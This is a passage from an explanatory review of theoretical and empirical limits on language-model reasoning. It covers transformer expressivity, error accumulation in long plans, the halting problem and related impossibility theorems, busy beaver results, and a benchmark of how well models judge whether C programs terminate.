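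The amount of reasoning matters a great deal. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects results for different amounts, where $n$ is the length of the input. The results assume slightly different kinds of attention.

| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
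| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer program can solve |

In the proofs for the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine. The model's text records every symbol the machine writes and every movement along the tape. To read the current cell, the model adds up the movements to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

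A transformer with unlimited reasoning could therefore imitate Fast Downward, or any other classical planner, step by step. The common objection that planning is PSPACE-complete applies no more to language models than to classical planners, which have the same worst cases.

However, these results show only that suitable parameters exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) leaves open whether training can find them. For example, ordinary training failed to teach transformers the path-star graph task, even though they can solve it. Real models can also write only a limited amount of reasoning.

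### Problems that need steps in sequence

A model has to generate reasoning tokens one after another, which takes time. Parallel computation is often easier to add, with a wider model or many attempts at once. But Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that parallel computation can't replace sequential steps for some problems, which they call inherently serial.

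Their main example is computing the output of a deep circuit. Each gate's value depends on earlier gates, so the obvious method is to evaluate them in order, and nobody knows a general shortcut. The problem is P-complete, so if highly parallel computation could solve it, such computation could also solve every other problem in P. A guess at all the gate values is easy to check in parallel, but the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of gates.

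Liu and colleagues also cite experiments. On four mathematics benchmarks, longer reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter answers with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated walking task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096.

The experiments fit the hypothesis but are fairly weak evidence for it. A majority vote is a poor way to use parallel attempts, because it discards a correct answer that comes up only once, while a verifier would keep it. Liu and colleagues also report that Monte Carlo tree search plays the board game Hex better when it examines more positions. But a larger search adds work that could be done in parallel as well as sequential steps, so the gain may not come from the sequential steps.

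The hypothesis has a consequence for diffusion models, which some developers use in place of models that write one token at a time. A diffusion model starts from noise and refines its output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if each round can do only what TC⁰ allows, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited rounds run in sequence. Their theorem assumes that the space of possible outputs doesn't grow with the problem, so it may not cover a model that refines a whole plan at once.

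For planning in general, the number of steps is a bigger problem than their order. The hardest tasks seem to need exponentially many steps, which is too many to carry out in any order.

### Unproved assumptions and worst cases

Several of these limits depend on statements that most experts believe but nobody has proved:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Some planning tasks need $2^n - 1$ steps | Nothing unproved |
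| One pass can't solve every planning task | Nothing unproved |
| One pass can't follow any number of cup swaps | The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ |
| Some problems in P are inherently serial | Highly parallel circuits can't solve everything in P |
| No fast program always finds shortest Blocksworld plans | P ≠ NP |
| Polynomially long reasoning can't solve every planning task | P ≠ PSPACE |

A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he thinks a proof could come soon, after a run of AI proofs in related areas. Lance Fortnow is also convinced that P ≠ NP, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

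A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed for $n$ variables grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose time grows more slowly than that, with a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI published a similar result. "NP-hard" therefore shouldn't be read as "takes exponential time", even as a conjecture.

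The discovery makes no practical difference to planners. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Even the proved limits concern the worst case. A family of tasks is PSPACE-complete because some of its members are very hard, and the rest may be easy. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports that Bylander similarly attributed planners' strong performance in practice to methods that exploit the structure of a particular domain.

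### Easy and hard domains

Planning in a single domain can be much easier than planning in general. In Blocksworld, unstacking everything and rebuilding takes at most four actions per block. But finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, because blocks can obstruct each other in a circle. The planner then has to put some of them on the table temporarily, and the best blocks to choose in one group may depend on the choices in other groups.

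Sokoban is PSPACE-complete even when any valid plan will do. An arrangement of boxes and walls can simulate a computer with limited memory, much as Bylander's actions simulate a Turing machine.

| Task | Choosing the actions | Length of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Binary counter | No choice | $2^n - 1$ steps for $n$ bits |
| Tower of Hanoi | Simple recipe | $2^n - 1$ steps for $n$ disks |
| Blocksworld, any plan | Simple recipe | At most four steps per block |
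| Blocksworld, shortest plan | NP-hard | At most four steps per block |
| Sokoban, any plan | PSPACE-complete | Can be exponential |

The same percentage can therefore mean different things on different tests. A high score in Blocksworld or Spanner shows that a model can find a routine and carry it out accurately, which is useful but requires little search. A high score in Sokoban would be better evidence of search, but neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Scorpion Maidu solved half of its tasks. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, but that doesn't show how hard these particular tasks were, since people can solve many Sokoban puzzles.

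Scores for valid and shortest plans also measure performance on different problems, even with the same blocks. Some shortest plans are easy to find too, including those for most of the tasks Bohnet and colleagues used, so Gemini's success there doesn't show that it can solve the NP-hard cases.

### Do errors make long plans impossible?

A model that knows the right routine must still carry it out accurately. A well-known argument, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that language models will fail at long outputs because their errors accumulate. This probably happened on the Tower of Hanoi. If errors are independent and affect 1% of steps, a 200-step plan succeeds about 13% of the time. A plan of 1,729 steps, like the one GPT-5 found in Miconic, would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. The error rate would have to be near 0.04% for a plan that long to have even odds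 of success.

The arithmetic is right, but it rules out long plans only if the error rate stays high and the model can't correct its mistakes. GPT-5's plan is strong evidence that its error rate on that routine was far below 1%. But the plan was the longest success among hundreds of attempts and may have been lucky, so it doesn't establish a rate of 0.04%.

Correction can change the result completely. Futuhi and Sturtevant analyse a process that goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and recovers from an earlier mistake with probability at most $c$. In the long run, the probability of being wrong is at least

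$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c+\varepsilon}.$$

Without recovery this equals 1, so failure is certain. With a 1% error rate and a 50% chance of recovery, it is about 2%, however long the process runs.

A plan tolerates fewer mistakes than this formula implies, because one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid even if the later steps are right. The model has to find the mistake in its reasoning before it gives the final answer. To reduce its error rate from 1% to 0.04%, it would have to catch and fix 96% of its mistakes.

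A verifier makes this easier, especially if it checks every step. If it checks only complete plans, ten independent attempts would raise the chance of a valid 200-step plan from 13% to about 76%, but would barely help with 1,729 steps. A verifier that rejects each impossible action immediately lets the model try that step again, so 1,729 steps would need only about 17 extra tries. Such a verifier doesn't catch actions that are possible but harmful, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

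Errors can also become more frequent as the text grows. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if irrelevant text keeps accumulating in the model's input, the error rate approaches that of a random guess from the whole vocabulary. Showing the model only the current instruction keeps the rate constant. Their theorem describes an idealised model in the long run, and valid plans of more than a thousand steps suggest that accuracy can decline slowly in practice. One mistake can also cause others, because a model that writes down the wrong position for a block may rely on it later. The assumption of independent errors at a constant rate is too pessimistic about models that check their work, but for these reasons it may be too optimistic about models that don't.

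### How far more computation moves the limits

Scaling alone adds little depth to a single pass. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but only about four times as many layers (126 against 32), and the TC⁰ limit applies to both models.

Longer reasoning gets around that limit. The plan length it allows grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but success rates rise more slowly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a pattern in which AI agents' overall success rate in tests rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens used in sequence. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million would then add about as many percentage points as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

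Lower error rates have a larger effect. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, a model has even odds of completing a plan of about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, which is 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a five-step test, but it makes plans ten times as long feasible. Larger models, better training and more checking could all lower the error rate.

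More computation helps least with tasks that need exponential search. Searching every arrangement of 18 blocks takes about ten billion times as much work as searching every arrangement of 10, so ten billion times the computation would add only eight blocks. With the same increase, a planner that unstacks every block and then rebuilds could go from 10 blocks to 100 billion. Where such a method exists, finding it helps far more than any realistic increase in computation. If P ≠ PSPACE, no fast method works for every planning task, and larger models will solve only somewhat bigger versions of the hardest ones.

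## The halting problem and what it rules out

With enough time and memory, a program could solve any Blocksworld or Sokoban task by working through all its states. Other problems can't be solved by any program, however much time and memory it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

It is often easy to tell whether a program will stop. A program that adds two numbers and prints the result will stop, and one that repeats an empty loop won't. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show this. Programs that haven't stopped yet are harder to judge, because some run forever without repeating themselves. For example, a program can test larger and larger numbers until it finds a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. It runs forever exactly when the conjecture is true,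 so a general method for the halting problem would settle every conjecture of this kind.

### Why no program can solve it

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof, which assumes that a solver exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose the program `halts(p, x)` always answers correctly whether program `p` stops on input `x`.
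2. A programmer can then write a short program `q`, which takes the text of a program `p` as its input and runs `halts(p, p)`. This call answers whether `p` stops when it receives its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, `q` goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, `q` stops at once.
4. Now run `q` on its own text. If `halts(q, q)` answers yes, `q` loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If it answers no, `q` stops, so the answer was wrong again.

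In code, `q` is only a few lines long, apart from the solver inside it:

```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return
```

The proof uses only the fact that `halts` is a program, so it applies whether `halts` has ten lines or a trillion parameters, and whether it takes a second or a century to answer. A larger solver may well answer correctly about the old `q`, but a programmer can put that solver into the same few lines to make a new program that the solver can't answer correctly about.

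A language model and the loop that picks its tokens together form a program. The system is still a program when developers add longer reasoning, tree search, a verifier or a classical planner. Picking tokens at random doesn't help, because another program could calculate which answer is more probable and always give that one. So neither scaling alone nor test-time compute can produce a model that solves the halting problem.

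People usually credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never mentions halting. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will print infinitely many digits or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second question is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referring argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

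Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program correctly identifies prime numbers.

### From programs to plans

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show how to turn any program into a planning task. A state is a complete snapshot of the running program, including its memory and the line it has reached. A move carries out one step of the program. The starting state is the snapshot before the first step, and the goal is any snapshot in which the program has halted. A plan therefore exists exactly when the program halts. As with the binary counter, each state allows only one move, so the planner has no choices to make, and the difficulty is in knowing whether the moves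 ever end.

Classical planning remains decidable despite this translation, because a classical task has finitely many states, which a planner can check one by one, whereas a program may use more and more memory. Bylander could translate Turing machines into STRIPS tasks only because he limited the length of the tape.

Numbers without an upper limit remove this restriction. In *Planning over Integers*, Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023) studied a very simple kind of numeric planning, in which an action can only compare a variable with a fixed number or add a fixed number to it. They used it to express the Collatz problem. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody had proved this when the study appeared.

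The planning task needs two numeric variables, $x$ and $y$, and a switch with three settings. The table shows how its actions turn 7 into 22.

| Actions | $x$ | $y$ | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 7 | 0 | Neutral |
| Subtract 2 from $x$ and add 1 to $y$, three times | 1 | 3 | Neutral |
| Set the switch to "odd", because $x$ is now 1, and add 2 to $x$ | 3 | 3 | Odd |
| Add 6 to $x$ and subtract 1 from $y$, three times | 21 | 0 | Odd |
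| Add 1 to $x$ and reset the switch | 22 | 0 | Neutral |

Three similar actions handle even numbers, so the task has seven actions. The goal is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ with the switch in neutral, which is possible exactly when the Collatz sequence reaches 1.

John Conway proved in 1987 that for at least one rule of the Collatz type, no program can tell, for every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. The translation works for such rules too, so numeric planning is undecidable even with two numeric variables and one switch, though the switch may need more settings than it does for the ordinary Collatz rule. The translation doesn't prove that the ordinary Collatz problem is undecidable.

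Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) proved in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* that a program can always find out whether a plan exists if the task has two numeric variables and no switch. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) lists results for tasks in which actions take time or quantities change continuously.

| Kind of planning | Can one program always tell whether a plan exists? |
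|---|---|
| Classical tasks | Yes |
| One or two unlimited numbers and nothing else | Yes |
| Two unlimited numbers and a switch | No |
| Three unlimited numbers | No |
| Actions that take time but can't overlap with themselves | Yes |
| Actions that can overlap with themselves, in continuous time | No |
| Mixtures of separate actions and continuous change | Not in general |

Limiting the numbers, as the capacity of a truck's tank limits its fuel, makes numeric planning decidable again because it leaves finitely many states. Limiting the length of the plan also makes it decidable, because a planner can try every sequence of actions up to that length. Deciding whether there is a delivery plan of at most a thousand steps may still take a very long time.

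The halting problem can't explain why models fail at Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, Sokoban or the railway puzzles, because each of these tasks has finitely many states.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan presented their paper at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. Their main result concerns systems that are allowed to answer "don't know". It depends on three definitions:

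- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. For each question, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. Panigrahy and Sharan prove it using a program built around the system, which they name `Gödel_program`. We first assume that the system, $A$, always finishes and doesn't use randomness. The program runs $A$ on the question of whether `Gödel_program` itself always stops. If $A$ answers yes, the program loops forever. Otherwise, the program stops.

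If $A$ answered that the program always stops, that answer would be wrong. An accurate $A$ therefore never gives this answer, which means that the program does always stop. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be accurate can be sure of this by the same argument, but $A$ can never output it.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. In that version, `Gödel_program` takes a finished record of $A$ judging some program $P$, rather than running $A$ itself, and checks that every step in the record is one $A$ could have taken. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that $P$ always stops, `Gödel_program` runs $P$ and returns a changed version of its output. Given a record in which $A$ approved `Gödel_program` itself, the program would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible.

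For planning, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that stops if $A$ outputs that the program will run forever, and otherwise loops. If $A$ is accurate, this program never stops, so the corresponding planning task has no plan. People who trust $A$ can prove this in a few lines, but $A$ can't give that answer. With a different program, and an $A$ that always finishes, they get a task that has a plan, although $A$ can't output that it does.

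The time-bounded version concerns a question that is decidable. It asks whether a program will stop within $T$ steps, which anyone can find out by running it for $T$ steps. The program runs $A$ on this question about itself, stops if the answer is no, and otherwise loops. Suppose $A$ answers no after $T'$ steps. The program then stops after $T' + c$ steps, where $c$ is the small number of steps it takes outside $A$. If

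$$T' + c < T,$$

the program has stopped within the limit, so $A$ was wrong. A yes would also be wrong, because the program would then loop. An accurate system that runs for less than about $T$ steps must therefore answer "don't know". If $T$ is a trillion, it needs almost a trillion steps, while people who trust it can prove that the answer is no in a few lines, however large $T$ is.

This version matters more for real computers, whose memory is finite. Whether a program with finite memory stops is decidable in principle, but even one kilobyte of memory can be in about $10^{2466}$ states, too many for any computer to check.

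Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result to systems that give probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system must abstain. Another extension covers other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

They also reply to three likely objections:

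- The theorem concerns specially constructed cases, and a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They agree, but think it important to know the limits of a technology that attracts so much investment.
- A developer could train the system to recognise the program that defeats it. But the result is a new system, and someone can build a new program around that one.
- People also make mistakes and have limited time. The paper doesn't argue that human reasoning is better overall, only that people who trust the system can solve some problems that it can't.

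The theorem is correct, but it gives people an advantage only because its program is built to contradict a machine. A program could instead phone a mathematician who never makes a false claim, ask her whether it will stop, and then do the opposite of what she says. She would have to answer "don't know", while an AI system that assumes her claims are true could work out what the program will do. People therefore have no general advantage over machines, because each side can answer questions about the other that the other can't answer about itself.

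The definitions also differ greatly from everyday usage. A language model that picks tokens from its whole vocabulary isn't accurate in this sense, because it gives every wrong answer some tiny probability. A coin flip counts as human-level at yes-or-no questions, because it has some chance of being right. This weak standard for "human-level" makes the theorem stronger, since an accurate and trusted system can't meet even that. But it also means little follows from the theorem about "human-level" AI as most people understand the term.

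In the first version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) used "safe" for what they now call "accurate". Someone who read only the title could easily have concluded that safe artificial general intelligence is impossible, although "safe" meant only that a system never makes false claims.

### Does undecidability make errors unavoidable?

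In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that undecidable questions force every language model, whatever its size, to give infinitely many wrong answers.

The proof is by contradiction. If a model answered the halting question wrongly in only finitely many cases, a programmer could put the correct answers for those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the number of wrong answers must be infinite.

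This is correct for a model that always answers, which the theorem assumes by defining the model as a function whose only outputs are 0 and 1. Mohsin and colleagues write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". Refusing does make the model incomplete, but it doesn't produce a false answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) has the same gap in its argument, since it concedes that a model can "guess or refuse" and still concludes that false answers are inevitable.

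A simple checker can answer some halting questions without ever making a false claim. It runs any program that doesn't use randomness for up to a billion steps. If the program stops, the checker reports that it halts. If the program's complete memory state repeats, the checker reports that it will run forever, because the same steps must follow again. Otherwise it answers "don't know". Raising the limit to a trillion steps would let it answer more questions, but some programs would remain undecided at any limit.

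Turing's theorem implies that every solver of the halting problem will, on some programs, give a wrong answer, decline to answer or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues are right that a larger model can't avoid all three, but they are wrong that it must make false claims, because it could decline to answer or run forever instead.

Whether a model abstains depends largely on its training. Mohsin and colleagues themselves point out that many benchmarks score "don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. A developer can change the scoring, although the theorem would still hold.

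They also use a more general argument from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Given a list of models and a list of questions, we can define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. But this definition of "correct" is chosen only to contradict the models, so the argument doesn't show that they must be wrong about anything people want to know.

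A second theorem is meant to show that each model is wrong infinitely often. The printed proof doesn't work because it assigns question $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so each model gets only one question. The proof is easy to repair by using an order that returns to every model infinitely often, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and so on.

Infinitely many errors can be extremely rare. A model that is wrong only about programs numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million programs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem from *Hallucination is Inevitable* and argues that the theorem needn't matter much in practice.

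### People and classical planners

Classical planners are programs, so Turing's proof applies to them as much as to language models. No extension of Fast Downward, for example, could decide for every numeric planning task whether a plan exists.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought can't be the work of a program. Their argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that these statements are true.

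The argument is widely disputed. As Panigrahy and Sharan explain, a core objection is that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's statement for a system is true only if the system is consistent. A person whose reasoning followed such a system would have to know that it was consistent to be justified in accepting the statement. People are often wrong about much simpler matters, so it seems a lot to assume that they could know this.

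The halting problem alone is no reason to expect a person to plan better than a language model. If the brain's activity is computable, people have no general method for solving the halting problem either. Anyone who claims that the brain's activity isn't computable would have to show that separately.

### The busy beaver

The halting problem is undecidable only when it covers infinitely many programs. For any single program, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer. People may not know which one does, but the question is still decidable. Likewise, a table of correct answers exists for any finite set of programs, even if nobody has worked it out.

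Mathematicians have completed one such table for a very large set. The busy beaver problem asks for $S(n)$, the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols can take when started on a blank tape. The states here are the machine's internal settings, not whole snapshots. Anyone who knows $S(n)$ can settle the halting question for every such machine by running it for $S(n)$ steps, because a machine that is still going after that will never stop. Therefore, no single program can calculate $S(n)$ for every $n$.

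A machine with five states has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either stops the machine or writes one of two symbols, moves left or right, and switches to one of five states, which makes 21 options. There are therefore

$$21^{10} \approx 17 \text{ trillion}$$

machines, although many are equivalent. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, someone had to show that every other machine either stops no later or never stops.

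An online group of mostly amateur researchers completed this proof in 2024 and verified a version of it with the proof checker Coq. The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, credits both general methods, such as one that detects loops, and separate proofs for a few stubborn machines, such as "Skelet #17". It took 35 years to settle the halting question for all five-state machines that start from a blank tape. The result is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for all programs. The theorem doesn't establish how many programs are hard, so experiments are needed to find out how often language models are right about ordinary ones.

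The same problem for six states is still open, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. Whether it stops depends on a problem similar to Collatz's, the kind that Gnad and colleagues wrote as a planning task. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine that stops only after more than

$$10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8$$

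steps. Here $10\uparrow\uparrow 8$ is a tower of powers, $10^{10^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}$, with eight tens. That number gives the height of a second tower, whose value gives the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that writing such numbers out in standard notation is physically impossible. Simply running the machine to see whether it stops is therefore hopeless, and researchers have to prove how it behaves.

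AI systems have begun to help with such proofs. Darth Sahara (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a Gemini-based system from Google DeepMind found and formally proved rules for the behaviour of 11 Turing machines. In November 2026, someone used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that stops only if New Foundations, an alternative set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. According to a description of the work quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, GPT-6 Astra produced the idea behind a new argument in the proof, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into code for the proof checker Lean.

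A given set of axioms may not settle whether even a single machine halts. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer wrote that the smallest known machine whose halting is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, appears to have 549 states. If ZFC is consistent, nobody can prove from those axioms alone whether this machine halts. Stronger axioms could settle the question for this machine, but no choice of axioms would give a program that solves the halting problem for every machine.

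## How well models judge whether programs stop

No program can solve the halting problem in every case, but that doesn't settle how often a language model is wrong about ordinary programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) measured this on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, in which specialised tools compete to analyse code. A program counts as terminating only if it stops on every possible input, and 65.6% of the programs do. The model can answer that a program terminates, that it doesn't, or "unknown".

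### When an answer is worth the risk

The competition punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct and with a valid proof | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct but without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

The largest penalty is for missing an endless loop, which could freeze real software. One such mistake cancels 16 correct answers. If $p$ is the probability that a program terminates, the answer "terminates" earns on average

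$$2p - 32(1-p) = 34p - 32.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 32/34, or about 94%. At 90% confidence, the answer loses 1.4 points on average, so answering "unknown" is better.

The threshold for "does not terminate" also depends on the proof. If $q$ is the probability that the program can run forever and $w$ is the chance that the model's proof of this is valid, the answer pays only if

$$q > \frac{16}{16 + w}.$$

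The threshold is again about 94% if the proof is certain to be valid, but it rises to 97.5% if only 41% of the proofs are valid.

### Ten answers that must agree

Sultan and colleagues had each model answer 20 times per program. For their main results, they drew ten of these answers at random, ignored any "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise the final answer was "unknown". They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores.

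| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers | Programs without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The winning tool, PROTON, scored 3,685 out of a possible 4,079. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, ahead of the tools UAutomizer (3,334) and AProVE (2,219). GPT-4o was the only model tested that does not reason before it answers. With one answer per program, it scored far below 0, the score a program would get by always printing "unknown".

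Requiring ten matching answers helped mainly because the models rarely abstained otherwise. The prompt recommended abstaining when unsure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 0.3% of answers and GPT-5 in 0.5%. The requirement also suits the scoring. If nine out of ten answers are "terminates", and this share reflects the model's real confidence, 90% is too low to risk the penalty.

The order at the top is less certain than the scores suggest. The competition divides the programs into four categories and gives each category the same weight, although one has only 34 programs and another has about 1,800. In the smallest category, changing a single correct "terminates" into a wrong one lowers the total score by

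$$\frac{34}{34} \times \frac{2{,}328}{4} = 582,$$

which is more than three times PROTON's lead over GPT-5. The models also used different resources from the tools, which had 15 minutes on four processor cores per program, and the researchers did not enter the models in the official competition.

### Proving that a program can run forever

To earn a point for "does not terminate", a model has to supply a witness, which is a description of an endless run that another program can check. One of the study's examples is a short loop:

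```
int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
while (i >= -5 && i <= 5) {
    if (i > 0) i = i - 1;
    if (i < 0) i = i + 1;
}
```

The first line gives `i` an arbitrary value. If the value is between −5 and 5, the loop moves it one step at a time to 0, where it stays forever. The witness is a graph whose nodes are states of the program and whose arrows are steps between them. Here it needs three nodes: the start of the program, the point before `i` gets its value, and the top of the loop. An arrow labelled `i = 0` leads from the top of the loop back to itself. A validator then checks that the program can reach the top of the loop with `i` at 0 and repeat the loop.

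Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a valid witness. The figure was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other models. The runs GPT-5 described often did not match the program. Formatting errors were rarely the reason a witness was invalid, and GPT-5 made none.

A model can be right about whether a program stops and still give a wrong witness. In a second example, a loop adds 1 to a negative number until it reaches 0, but leaves −5 unchanged. Meta's model CWM correctly determined that the loop never ends if the number starts at −5 or below. But the cycle in its witness included the line that adds 1, which the program skips while the number is stuck at −5.

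The rate is low partly because Sultan and colleagues checked witnesses only with UAutomizer, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators does. The programs' length also seems to matter. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness in 80% of attempts. When the researchers asked for a simpler kind of answer, a formula for all the inputs that make the program run forever, the model was right 87% of the time. On 40 more programs, where the formula involves products or squares, it was right 76.7% of the time.

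Models lose few points for missing witnesses because the scoring gives witnesses little weight. Witnesses can earn at most 577 of the 4,079 available points, one for each program that doesn't terminate. GPT-5 probably lost about 340 points through missing or invalid witnesses, about twice PROTON's lead. Most of the points are for correct "terminates" verdicts, which are worth two points each and which a model doesn't have to prove. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model's verdicts are usually right, but weak evidence that it could prove them.

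### Program length and memorisation

The programs range from 45 to almost 97,000 tokens, and average scores were lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492. The programs for which it gave valid witnesses averaged 4,874 tokens, compared with 10,356 for those where its witnesses were invalid.

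Longer programs also tend to be more complicated in other ways, so length may not be the cause. GPT-5 failed on 15% of the multi-threaded programs, in which several sequences of instructions run side by side, but on almost none of those that test ordinary loops, arrays or recursion.

The competition's programs and their correct verdicts are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. One of their reasons is that correct verdicts often came with invalid witnesses, but a model that remembered a verdict without its proof would produce the same pattern. The formulas are better evidence, because the researchers wrote the correct ones themselves and no answers in that format were available online, but they cover only 80 programs, and the first 40 are short.

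### Why Turing's theorem allows this

GPT-5's score doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the model faced a finite set of programs, could answer "unknown", and still made some mistakes. Every program in the set has a known verdict, so the competition leaves out cases like Antihydra, where nobody knows whether the program stops.

Sultan and colleagues suggest that undecidable problems may suit language models better than decidable ones such as planning, because exhaustive search cannot solve them and good guesses matter more. They contrast their results with models' poor performance against classical planners, but the planning studies they cite are from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since caught up with the best planners, so the contrast has mostly disappeared. A better explanation for both results is that many of the test cases have a structure that a model can recognise and use.

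### Newer models and proofs that loops end

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, used newer ones for the part that the competition doesn't require, which is proving that a program stops. Such a proof usually relies on a ranking function, a quantity that gets smaller each time the loop runs and cannot keep falling forever. If $s$ is the state before a pass through the loop and $s'$ the state after it, the function $f$ must satisfy

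$$f(s) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(s) > f(s').$$

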